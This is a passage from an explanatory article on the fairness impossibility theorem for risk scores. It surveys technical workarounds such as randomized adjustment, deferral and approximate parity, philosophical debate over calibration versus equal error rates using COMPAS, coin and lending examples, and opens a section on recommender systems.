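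In their other, more informative experiment, they applied fairness methods from two popular software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. The same thing happened when they trained a logistic regression with a penalty on imbalance. A heavier penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and the total. Penalizing only the gap among positives also reduced the gap among negatives in some data sets, but in COMPAS it shifted the gap among negatives so much that its sign changed.

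Such methods can still be useful. A court might accept considerable miscalibration to eliminate a gap in false alarm rates between groups. But it should expect one problem to grow as the other shrinks, and only a better predictor reduces their total.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The link between accuracy and unfairness is weaker when the outcome is a quantity, such as income. The proof works up to the last step, where the two covariances no longer have to be multiples of the same number. What remains is

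imbalance + miscalibration = Cov(share in group 1 given Y, average error given Y)

where the error is Y − S. The total is large when members of one group are concentrated at the outcomes that the score tends to underestimate. If the errors average out in the right places, it can be zero.

Elzayn and Goldin give an example of an imperfect predictor that satisfies both conditions. The outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only feature is whether it is above one half. The best prediction is 0.25 for people in the lower half and 0.75 for those in the upper half. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and that within each half, group membership is independent of the outcome. The average outcome is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. The scores are calibrated in both groups because people with the same score have the same average outcome in either group.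 They are also balanced because everyone with the same outcome gets the same score.

More generally, calibration and balance can both hold if the features behind the score meet four conditions. The outcome must be independent of group among people with the same features, and the features must be independent of group among people with the same outcome. The features must also leave some uncertainty about the outcome, and each group's share of people must vary with the features. These conditions cannot all hold when the outcome is yes-or-no. Under the first two, a group's share among people with a given person's features must equal its share among people with that person's outcome, so if positives and negatives have different group shares, the features determine the outcome. In the example, the features determine only the half that a person's outcome lies in.

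Real data will rarely meet these requirements exactly. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility returns if group 1's share never falls (or never rises) as the outcome increases and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. Their example meets the first condition but not the second, since the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half. Cautious predictors tend to pull their estimates towards the average, so they may well face the same conflict as predictors of a yes-or-no outcome.

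### Keeping calibration and one balance condition

For yes-or-no outcomes, one option is to keep calibration within groups and only one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues worked out how to do this in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), but found the result unsatisfactory.

A calibrated score places each group on its own line, which runs from giving everyone the group's base rate to perfect prediction. If negatives must have the same average score in both groups, each choice of that average fixes a single point on each line. When the scores for the group whose negatives have the higher average are already as good as they can be, the only way to equalize the averages is to make the other group's scores worse, moving it back down its line.

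The method does this by withholding information. It picks members of the better-served group at random, with probability α, and gives them the group's base rate instead of their own score. The scores remain calibrated, because the people it picks are positive at the base rate. The right probability is

α = (target − current) / (average with no information − current)

where each term is the average score of the group's negatives.

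In the two-group example, the target is the average score among group 1's negatives, 0.32, which is also the score everyone in group 2 would get with no information. So α = (0.32 − 0.235) / (0.32 − 0.235) = 1, and the method has to discard all of the tool's information about group 2. Equalising the positives instead also gives α = 1, but for group 1. The example is at the limit of what is possible, because if group 2's base rate were any lower, even discarding all the information would not equalise the negatives.

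The conflict is smaller when the base rates are closer. If 40 people in group 2 answered yes instead of 20, its base rate would be 44% and its negatives would average 0.286. Withholding the scores of 22% of the group would then raise that average to 0.32. But it would also lower the average for group 2's positives from 0.64 to 0.59, doubling the gap between that average and the 0.68 for group 1's positives. This follows from the identity, since the method lowers accuracy and the larger total that results can only come from the positives.

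Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three data sets:

- To predict whether people earned more than $50,000, they equalised the average score of positive men and women. This was feasible, but it widened the gap among negatives.
- To predict heart conditions in 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and equalised a weighted cost in which a missed condition counted three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups had nearly equal costs to begin with, so the change was small. Equal total costs still leave the groups with different mixtures of errors.
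- With COMPAS, they tried to equalise the average score of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. This was impossible. White defendants would have needed scores worse than their base rate alone.

The method's drawbacks are that it achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group and better for nobody, and that it chooses at random which members of that group are affected. A different method could spread the added errors more evenly within the group, but Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated method can achieve the same equality with fewer errors. They also proved that equalising a second, different measure of error would require perfect prediction. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates, or gathering better data on the group with the worse predictions.

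### Equal errors in the decisions only

Reich and Vijaykumar get further by requiring equal error rates of the decisions but not of the calibrated scores behind them. They consider a lender or judge who receives the scores, may know each person's group and acts in their own interest. If a false positive is k times as bad for the decision-maker as a false negative, the best cutoff is k/(k + 1) for both groups, because the scores are calibrated.

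The algorithm first looks for the pair of error rates with the lowest loss that both groups can have at that cutoff. It then reassigns people's scores, partly at random, to produce the most accurate calibrated scores that give those error rates.

In the two-group example, with a cutoff of 0.5, the best pair is a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 45.9%. To reach it, the tool would flag about two-thirds of the people in group 1 who answered yes, chosen at random. In group 2 it would flag everyone who answered yes and a random 8% of those who answered no.

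| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Positives among flagged people | 80% | 65% |
| Positives among unflagged people | 35% | 20% |

The last two rows can serve as the scores, since they are calibrated and the cutoff falls between them in both groups. But the expected number of mistakes rises from 40 to about 54, and a flag no longer means the same thing in both groups. The method also works only if the cutoff is known. Reich and Vijaykumar show how to allow for a range of cutoffs, but this makes the scores less accurate and solutions harder to find.

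The loss can be much smaller when the data are rich. Using an American household survey with over 1,800 features, Reich and Vijaykumar simulated a lender that approves only people with about a 90% chance of paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those without. The adjustment, which here equalised only the approval rate of creditworthy applicants, brought both figures to 72.7%. It raised the lender's losses by about 3%, and calibrating the scores did not raise them further.

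The common practice of leaving sensitive features out of the data lowered the approval rates of creditworthy applicants to 60.3% and 51.8%. Both groups were worse off than under the adjustment, and the lender lost more. But the adjustment also denied loans to some creditworthy applicants with more education who would have got them under the original scores.

### Passing cases to a person

A classifier can also leave some cases for a person to decide. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that choosing these cases carefully can make both error rates and both predictive values equal across groups among the remaining cases.

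In the two-group example, suppose the tool makes no decision on 30 randomly chosen people from the 50 high scorers in group 1 and 30 from the 80 low scorers in group 2. That leaves each group with 20 people who score 0.8 and 50 who score 0.2. The remaining cases are statistically identical across the groups, so every measure is equal, including the base rate, which is now 37% in both.

This uses the theorem's exception for equal base rates, but it moves the difficulty to the cases handed to a person. That person gets 30 people from group 1, of whom 80% are positive, and 30 from group 2, of whom 20% are positive, so the base rates differ by 60 percentage points instead of 18. Unless that person predicts perfectly, the theorem still applies to the whole process, as Canetti and colleagues acknowledge.

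On the COMPAS data, their method had to pass on about 36% of all decisions if it passed on only Black defendants. If it passed on only white defendants, it had to pass on about 25% of all decisions, or about two-thirds of the white defendants. Passing on an equal share of each group also came to about 25%. The cases it passed on mostly had very high or very low scores, where the tool's predictions were most certain, whereas one would normally want a person to look at the doubtful cases in the middle. A simpler method passes on those middle cases and needed to pass on fewer than 20% of the decisions, but it equalises only the predictive values, and it set a much stricter standard for Black defendants than for white ones.

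Handing over a case can itself do harm. A defendant may have to stay in jail until a hearing, and a delayed loan is harder on a poor applicant than on a rich one. The judge who takes over may be biased too. It also isn't clear how to count the errors. Canetti and colleagues leave the deferred cases out, but one could also count each of them as correct. That makes sense when a patient goes on to a very accurate test, but much less sense when a defendant goes before an overworked judge.

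Researchers later tried to choose cases for review in a way people can understand. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) presents a classifier that abstains when its prediction is uncertain or appears unfair. Users can inspect the predictions rejected as unfair, so a reviewer at least knows what to look for.

### When people respond to the rule

All of these methods take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people know how the classifier will treat them when they decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax. If the base rates depend on how people respond to the classifier, an institution can try to equalize those rates across groups.

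Here a person is positive if they comply, and a flag is good news, such as approval or no audit. Complying costs each person some amount c, which varies from person to person. Let r be the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than with an unfavourable one. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), so a person complies if

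c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates by making some decisions at random. They then set the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies, which makes the base rates equal. When the base rates and error rates are both equal, the positive predictive values are equal too. They prove that this is always possible if the stakes can differ between groups.

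Whether the stakes have to differ depends on the costs of complying. Three of their examples show the range:

- Costs have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups, but are higher on average in one. Without any incentive, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply. No shared level of stakes can close the gap. One solution gives the first group no stakes at all and the second group stakes high enough to bring compliance up to 50%.
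- Costs are again higher on average in one group, but they are more spread out in the other group, which includes some people with very high costs. A single, fairly high level of stakes brings compliance to 84% in both groups.
- Costs are lower on average in one group and more spread out in the other. The only shared stakes that work are negative, so they punish compliance, and only 16% of each group complies.

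The first example is the most troubling, because higher costs across the board are a natural way to describe a disadvantaged group. To equalize the statistics in that case, the institution has to attach different consequences to the same decision. Penn and Patty note that fines linked to income already do something similar, but take no position on when this is justified.

The model doesn't apply to things people can't change in response to a classifier, such as a medical diagnosis or a past crime. An institution would also need to know how burdensome compliance is for each group, and the model assumes that it can't observe this for individuals. The proof shows only that a solution exists. The classifier it constructs gives a favourable decision to half of the people who don't comply, which few tax authorities would accept.

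### Allowing small differences

Exact equality may not be necessary. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) argues that most practitioners would be content if the groups' error rates and positive predictive values were within a few percentage points of each other, and that this is usually achievable.

They tested this on five real data sets, covering school tests in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census survey data from New York. Combining different outcomes with attributes such as sex and race gave 32 cases. In each case they checked whether any list of people to flag would keep the differences between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value to at most 5 percentage points each. They fixed the list's length in advance and required 30% of the people on it to be negative, to make it realistically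 imperfect. In 29 of the 32 cases, such a list existed for at least one length.

Suitable lists were easier to find when the groups' base rates were close to each other or near 50%. For long commutes in New York, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, and suitable lists could contain anything from 5% to 55% of the people. For a German test in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones, and no list of any length was suitable.

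These results show only that such lists exist, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. The program that searched for them knew everyone's outcome and could pick whichever positives and negatives produced the required numbers. A real classifier has to work from features, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding one that produces such lists is a separate problem.

A tolerance of 5 points is also very loose when the list is short. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men were positive, and only lists of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. A list of 5% that is right 70% of the time includes about 6% of the positives. It misses the other 94%, so it is not hard to keep the two groups' miss rates within 5 points of each other.

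The paper also derives a formula for how often both error rates and overall accuracy can be nearly equal across groups, but these three do not conflict in the way the theorem describes. A classifier that misclassifies 20% of positives and 20% of negatives is 80% accurate whatever the base rate. Only the results on positive predictive value bear on the theorem.

In Elzayn and Goldin's version of the identity for yes-or-no decisions, the imbalance comes from gaps in the two error rates, and the miscalibration comes from gaps in the positive predictive value and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who are positive). Bell and colleagues' results fit with the identity because they limit only three of these gaps and leave the false omission rate free.

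That matters a lot. In the two-group example, suppose the tool flags only 10 people from group 1 and 5 from group 2, picked at random from those who answered yes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| False negative rate | 84% | 87.5% | 3.5 |
| False omission rate | 46.7% | 29.5% | 17.2 |

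This passes the test by a wide margin. But the total in the identity has risen from 0.0298 to 0.0427, because flagging so few people loses most of the tool's information. About 93% of that total comes from the false omission rate. Short lists are only part of the reason, since a rule that flags 29 people in group 1 and 21 in group 2 can also pass, and its false omission rates differ by nearly 18 points.

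Limiting the fourth gap to 5 points as well would make the task impossible here. The weights on the error rates add up to at most a quarter, as do the weights on the predictive values, so if all four gaps were at most 5 points, the left-hand side of the identity would be at most 0.025. Every rule based on the tool's yes-or-no fact makes it at least 0.0298. The tolerance would have to be at least 6 points, and even that might not be enough.

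Earlier work showed that suitable lists exist. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, go further by adjusting the decisions of an already trained classifier, using a different mixture of thresholds for each group. On COMPAS and a data set on American incomes, the method approximately satisfied statistical parity, equal error rates and predictive parity together, with little loss of accuracy beyond what the constraints require.

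That answers the objection that nobody could build such a classifier, but its error rate among unflagged people would still differ between the groups. If it flags the same share of each group with the same positive predictive value, the whole difference in base rates must lie among the people it does not flag. With ProPublica's base rates of 51% and 39%, and half of each group flagged, the 12-point difference would become a 24-point difference in rearrest rates among people labelled low risk.

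## Which condition fairness requires

Each of the workarounds costs some calibration, balance or accuracy, and the mathematics does not settle which loss is the most unfair. Philosophers have therefore asked whether fairness really requires all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. If it does, there is a short argument that fair scores are usually impossible:

1. A score is fair only if it is calibrated within groups.
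2. A score is fair only if it is balanced for the positive class and for the negative class.
3. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score meets all three conditions.
4. Therefore, if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score is fair.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject premise 1 or premise 2. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) quotes several scholars who accept the conclusion, including Sandra Mayson, who wrote that race neutrality "is not attainable". But the conclusion is hard to believe for arbitrary groups. People whose surnames begin with A to M will almost never have exactly the same base rate as everyone else, so any imperfect score would be unfair to somebody because of their surname. One could restrict the premises to groups such as those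 defined by race or sex, but would then need to explain why the same pattern in the scores is unfair for some groups but not others.

The principle that we should treat like cases alike doesn't help us choose between the first two premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. It supports balance if people with the same outcome are alike, and calibration if people with the same score are alike.

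### People, coins and rooms

Hedden rejects premise 2. He looks for a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which conditions it violates, since those conditions can't be necessary for fairness. Real predictors are too controversial for this, so he invents one.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random into room A or room B. To estimate a person's chance of getting heads on a single toss, the predictor uses the number on the label as the score, and it predicts heads if that number is above 0.5.

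It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone because of their room. The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict better. But suppose that room A happens to get 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B gets 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, with these results:

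| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical conditions that researchers have proposed. The predictor violates ten of them and satisfies only calibration within groups. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem doesn't explain the violations. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

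Hedden argues that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making the predictor biased against either room, which answers the objection that a score can't be unfair if nothing depends on it. The argument also doesn't depend on coins. We could take any calibrated score for reoffending and randomly assign the people it covers to two rooms. The error rates might well differ between the rooms, but the score wouldn't be unfair to anyone because of their room.

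The example supports calibration less than it may seem to. Its scores are the true probabilities, so they are calibrated however people are distributed among the rooms, and the example could not have counted against calibration. Hedden argues for calibration separately and briefly. If the same score corresponded to different risks in two groups, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. He adds that this argument may support only the requirement that a score mean the same thing in each group, and that the rest of calibration may be a matter of accuracy.

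### Error rates and the distribution of risk

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict. This illustrates a general objection to judging fairness by error rates, known as inframarginality. Hedden traces it to Ian Ayres (2002) and to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who brought it into the debate about algorithms in 2018. On their view, a fair rule treats marginal cases, those close to the threshold, the same way in every group, so the least risky person it flags should be equally risky in each. Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold.

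The two-group example shows how misleading a comparison of false positive rates can be. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 negative people in group 1 (20%) and 4 of the 68 in group 2 (5.9%). Now suppose that 120 more people from group 1 enter the data, all certain to be negative and correctly scored 0. Group 1's false positive rate falls to 10 in 170, the same as group 2's. But the tool still wrongly flags the same 10 people, with the same scores and the same threshold. If the tool was unfair to them before, adding 120 other people to the data can't have made it fair. Similarly, a police force could lower its false positive rate for a group by screening more obviously innocent people.

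Equalising error rates can also do harm. Robert Long, who like Hedden favours calibration over equal error rates, gives a case in which a score is made less accurate for a protected group so that its false positive rate matches another group's. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, calls this a kind of levelling down, because it makes some people worse off without helping those who had a complaint. Pleiss and colleagues' method did much the same when it discarded all the information about group 2. Long accepts that a person wrongly flagged by a tool can complain about the mistake, but he denies that unequal false positive rates show that the person ran a higher risk of it because of their group.

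A weakness of the inframarginality objection is that it takes the risks as given. In Hedden's coin example, the labels on the coins determine which cases are marginal. Hedden admits that which people are marginal is always controversial, because it depends on which features the scorer considers. Members of one group may look borderline only because the tool has poor information about them.

### Whether people are like coins

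*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that Hedden's conclusion doesn't carry over to most real predictions. We can measure a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but we can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see how often he reoffends, so tools like COMPAS rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think this matters morally because we should treat people as individuals.

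Viganò and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that could set a driver's premium using either the driver's own record alone or the records of many people, some of them similar in age or gender. The second method, which may make the driver pay for strangers' accidents, is in their view pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless stronger reasons outweigh the objection. Stronger reasons often exist. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about similar patients if they make it more likely that a patient will survive. But a practice that needs this sort of justification may also have to meet further conditions, and one of them could be that its mistakes don't fall disproportionately on one group. Equal error rates might then be necessary for COMPAS, even though they aren't necessary in the coin example.

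This exposes a gap in Hedden's argument but does not establish that any error-rate condition is necessary. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which condition would be right. The moral difference they start from is also disputed. Frederick Schauer has argued that judging people on individual evidence involves generalising too. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalising from a person's own past differs from generalising from other people's pasts.

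Fleisher responds by modifying the coin example. Suppose that a factory makes the coins in batches, that all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and that each coin's label is based on tosses of other coins in its batch. Society uses the system to distribute a scarce good that it has decided to allocate by lottery. The scores are now based on data about other people's coins and have important consequences, but the predictor still seems fair. Hedden's version with real people in random rooms supports the same conclusion. Someone in the room with more errors could object that strangers' behaviour had determined their score, but everyone in the other room could make the same objection.

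Neither version reproduces the history behind real groups. A person's room has no effect on their coin, whereas race can affect where people live, how the police treat them and what the data record about them. Hedden acknowledges such differences, but says one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary for fairness in general. That is true, but courts need to know whether the condition is necessary in cases involving race.

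### Base rate tracking

In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different condition, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. It rests on the idea that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

Calibration rules out a fault that equal meaning of scores allows. Suppose the tool in the two-group example gave a score of 1 to everyone who now gets 0.8, and 0 to everyone who now gets 0.2. In both groups, a score of 1 would mean an 80% chance of being positive and a score of 0 would mean a 20% chance, so the scores would have equal meaning. But the average scores would be 0.5 and 0.2, a difference of 0.30 between groups whose base rates differ by only 0.18. Anyone who took these scores at face value would overestimate the difference between the groups.

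Calibration within groups is stricter and also rules this out. Base rate tracking is therefore most useful for scores that aren't probabilities, such as those of COMPAS, but such scores are also hard to compare with base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* uses four measures and finds that the tool departs significantly from base rate tracking.

Whether COMPAS exaggerates or understates the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants depends on how one reads its scores. If a higher-risk label is a prediction of a new arrest, then by ProPublica's counts COMPAS predicted one for 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants. This 24-point gap is twice the 12-point gap in base rates. But one could also replace each label with the share of all defendants with that label who had a new arrest, which was 62% for higher-risk labels and 32% for low ones. The gap between the groups' averages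 is then 7 points, which is smaller than the gap in base rates.

Eva also argued that calibration isn't necessary for fairness. In his example, an insurer gives some young and some old drivers a score of 1/20, although the true risk is 3/80 for the young drivers and only 1/40 for the old ones. At a score of 1/10, the error favours old drivers instead. The two errors cancel out, so Eva concludes that the insurer doesn't systematically favour either age group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that the insurer still treats an old driver with a good credit score worse than a comparable young one, and that this driver gains nothing from the undeserved luck of old drivers with bad credit.

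The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection to base rate tracking, which forbids treating two groups as equally risky when they aren't. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people regard this as a model of fairness.

Eva suggested that the condition could use ratios instead of differences. Suppose that two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3 and average scores of 5/6 and 1/2. Each average is 1/6 above its base rate, so the difference version holds. The ratio version fails because the first average is 1.25 times its base rate and the second is 1.5 times its base rate. Stewart and colleagues showed that switching to ratios doesn't avoid the conflict with balance.

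To help choose between such conditions, Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, asks what each would require if it held for every possible way of dividing people into groups, including groups of one person. The difference version would then require perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for every positive person and 0 for every negative one. The ratio version would allow a score of 0.1 for every positive person, as long as every negative person got 0. Stewart thinks this may count in favour of the difference version.

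Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning can hold together with balance even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

### Belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the debate over whether calibration or equal error rates is the right measure of fairness compares different kinds of thing, because calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant and error rates bear on what the judge should do. Fairness usually concerns how we act, so Hellman considers calibration a poor measure of it.

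Hellman recommends looking at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, but she does not conclude that error rates must be equal. In ProPublica's data, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones, so the tool tended to err harshly for Black defendants and leniently for white ones. Hellman regards a difference like this as a reason for suspicion, since the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself. Hedden's coin example supports her caution, because the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though nobody has been unfair.

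The distinction between belief and action isn't entirely clear. Hedden points to recent work in philosophy on how beliefs can wrong people. If someone at a party relies on base rates to assume that a Black man is a member of staff, the belief seems objectionable even if it doesn't affect what they do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal care. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) start from the welfare of the people being judged and give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which roughly means that nobody would prefer the other group's treatment. But they also link predictive parity to another welfare-based condition,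 prejudice-freeness, so concern for people's welfare doesn't clearly favour either equal error rates or predictive parity.

Hellman's main practical advice is to make scores more accurate, if necessary by letting the algorithm take race into account. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. A tool that ignored race would then overestimate the risk of Black defendants with unstable housing. Many developers believe that American law forbids using race to correct this, but Hellman argues that the law is less restrictive than they think. Elzayn and Goldin's identity also supports her advice, because it implies that only greater accuracy can reduce the total of imbalance and miscalibration.

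### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Even if fairness requires calibration, a calibrated score can be very unfair. Suppose Hedden's predictor used the labels in room A but ignored all the available information about the people in room B and gave each of them a score of 0.5. Half of the people in room B get heads, so the scores would still be calibrated in both rooms.

Eva imagined a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, and Fleisher uses the case to show that calibration isn't sufficient for fairness. Banks have done something similar through redlining, refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods as a way of refusing Black applicants.

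Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans. Applicants with a steady income have a 90% chance of repaying, and the others have a 40% chance. In the north of the city, 80% of applicants of either race have a steady income, so 80% repay. In the south, 40% have one, so 60% repay. The north is home to 80 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants, and the rest live in the south. The bank knows who has a steady income but scores applicants by district alone, giving 0.8 in the north and 0.6 in the south. It lends to everyone who scores above 0.7.

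| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 76 | 64 |
| Have a steady income | 72 | 48 |
| Get a loan if the bank scores by district | 80 | 20 |
| Get a loan if the bank scores by income | 72 | 48 |
| Have a steady income but no loan, scoring by district | 8 | 32 |

The district scores are calibrated for both races. They also satisfy base rate tracking, since the average scores, 0.76 and 0.64, equal the base rates. Yet the bank refuses two-thirds of the Black applicants who have a steady income, while lending to 16 white applicants who don't. It also harms its own business, because only 80% of its 100 loans are repaid, whereas with income scores it could make 120 loans, of which 90% would be repaid.

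The difference in error rates is a warning sign here. The bank turns away 75% of the Black applicants who would repay, compared with 16% of the white ones. If it scored people by income, the gap would narrow to about 33% versus 15%. It would not disappear, because fewer Black applicants in the example have a steady income.

Ruling out redlining takes a condition on the information behind the score. Once the bank knows a person's score, no other relevant fact that it could reasonably use should change its estimate. With X for these facts, the condition is:

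P(Y = 1 | S = s, X = x) = s

The district scores fail because people in the south with a steady income have a 90% chance of repaying but score 0.6. The income scores pass. In practice, one can approach this condition by requiring calibration within each race, among people with a steady income, and among people without one. This is an example of multicalibration, which means calibration in many groups at once, including overlapping ones.

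An auditor can't check the full condition from scores, outcomes and race alone. A bank that had no income data and made the best predictions it could from districts would produce the same figures as a bank that ignored incomes on purpose. The auditor has to find out what each bank knew and what more it could reasonably have learned. Similarly, Lazar and Stone (2023), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening the predictions for advantaged groups.

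Critics have also denied that calibration is necessary for fairness. Fleisher imagines a city in which Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint in their houses. Missing a contaminated house could leave children poisoned, and treating a clean one costs little, so the city's system gives every house the highest score and recommends treating them all. The same score now goes with a higher chance of lead in Black-owned houses, but no homeowner has a reasonable complaint. One could reply that this score is a decision to treat the house, not an estimate of risk. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen says he thinks we don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, and he doubts that algorithms call for a different standard.

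### What a score means for one person

Hu challenges the usual reason for valuing calibration, which is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. In her example, people who score 8 have an 80% chance of the outcome whether they are Black or white, and whether they are 35 or 20 years old. But men who score 8 have a 92.5% chance, and women who score 8 have a 67.5% chance. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman who scores 8. Her chance is 80% if we group her with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if we group her with women, and 70% if we group her with 20-year-old white women. Even if we know that the scores are calibrated by race, we still don't know which of these figures to use.

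Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores for more groups reduces it, but any imperfect score is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it gets wrong. And if we knew the right group for each person, we could use that group's rate instead of relying on calibration to justify the score.

Hu allows that calibration may be valuable for other reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that miscalibrated scores give judges a reason to consider race. That argument still seems to hold, but it applies equally to sex, age and anything else a judge can see, so it gives no special status to calibration by race.

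### Predictions, decisions and stakes

Much of the disagreement would go away if predictions and decisions had to meet different fairness conditions. The purpose of a prediction is to be accurate, while a decision gives people something they want or fear, such as a loan or time in jail. Predictive fairness is about whether the estimates are systematically wrong for some group, and allocative fairness is about who gets what. Stewart credits Fabian Beigang (2022) with stressing this distinction and arguing that each kind of fairness may need its own conditions. In the lending example, a bank that scored people by income would be making fair predictions. Whether it was fair to give loans to 72 white applicants and 48 Black ones would be a separate question.

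Reich and Vijaykumar showed that calibration and equal error rates can hold together if calibration applies to scores and equal error rates apply to decisions, although the decisions become less accurate. Hedden suggests that it may be better to leave a fair prediction alone and deal with injustice elsewhere. He compares this approach to keeping a congestion charge that falls heavily on poor drivers. Instead of exempting them, the city could cut their income tax, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. But he concedes that the people who design a score often have no control over taxes or sentencing, and that changing the score may then be the best they can do. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, blames the dilemma on the habit of judging decision procedures in isolation.

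Whether unequal error rates are unfair also depends on the stakes. Fleisher discusses a case by Clinton Castro in which a court offers free anger management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences, so harmless men are more likely to get an offer than harmless women. The false positive rates are unequal, as they were for COMPAS, but this seems perfectly fair. It would not seem fair if the court jailed these people instead. Hedden points out that none of the statistical conditions accounts for the consequences of errors.

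Fleisher concludes that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that violating one is at most evidence of unfairness. How strong the evidence is depends on what else we know about the case. This view is consistent with all the counterexamples, since evidence is sometimes misleading. But it doesn't give a regulator a rule to enforce, and someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

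As of 2026, philosophers had not agreed on which condition fairness requires. Hedden has argued for calibration, Hu has objected to that argument, and David Gray Grant has defended a version of equalised odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia says the literature has "a hole at its very center" because scholars often don't say what they think fairness is, and so talk past one another.

Elzayn and Goldin (January 2026) count both calibration and balance as conditions of fairness. They value calibration because decisions based on a miscalibrated score are less justified for one group than for the other, and balance because people with the same outcome should get the same treatment. But they consider premises 1 and 2 too strict, since a score that slightly violates a condition is only slightly unfair. On this view, the impossibility theorem implies that every imperfect score is unfair to some degree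 when base rates differ, and the practical question is how much unfairness of each kind to accept.

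## What calibrated scores do in a recommender system

A court's risk score informs a decision about one defendant at a time. In a recommender system, items compete for limited places on a screen, so an item's score matters only relative to other scores. Whether the scores need to be calibrated depends on how the system uses them.

### From candidates to a feed

A large service has too many items to examine each one closely for every user, so it narrows them down in stages. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, lists three stages for Explore, where Instagram suggests photos and videos. Retrieval collects candidates based on what the user has engaged with before, early-stage ranking shortens the list, and late-stage ranking orders the items that remain. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes similar layers across the app, which also ranks comments, notifications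 and suggestions of whom to tag.

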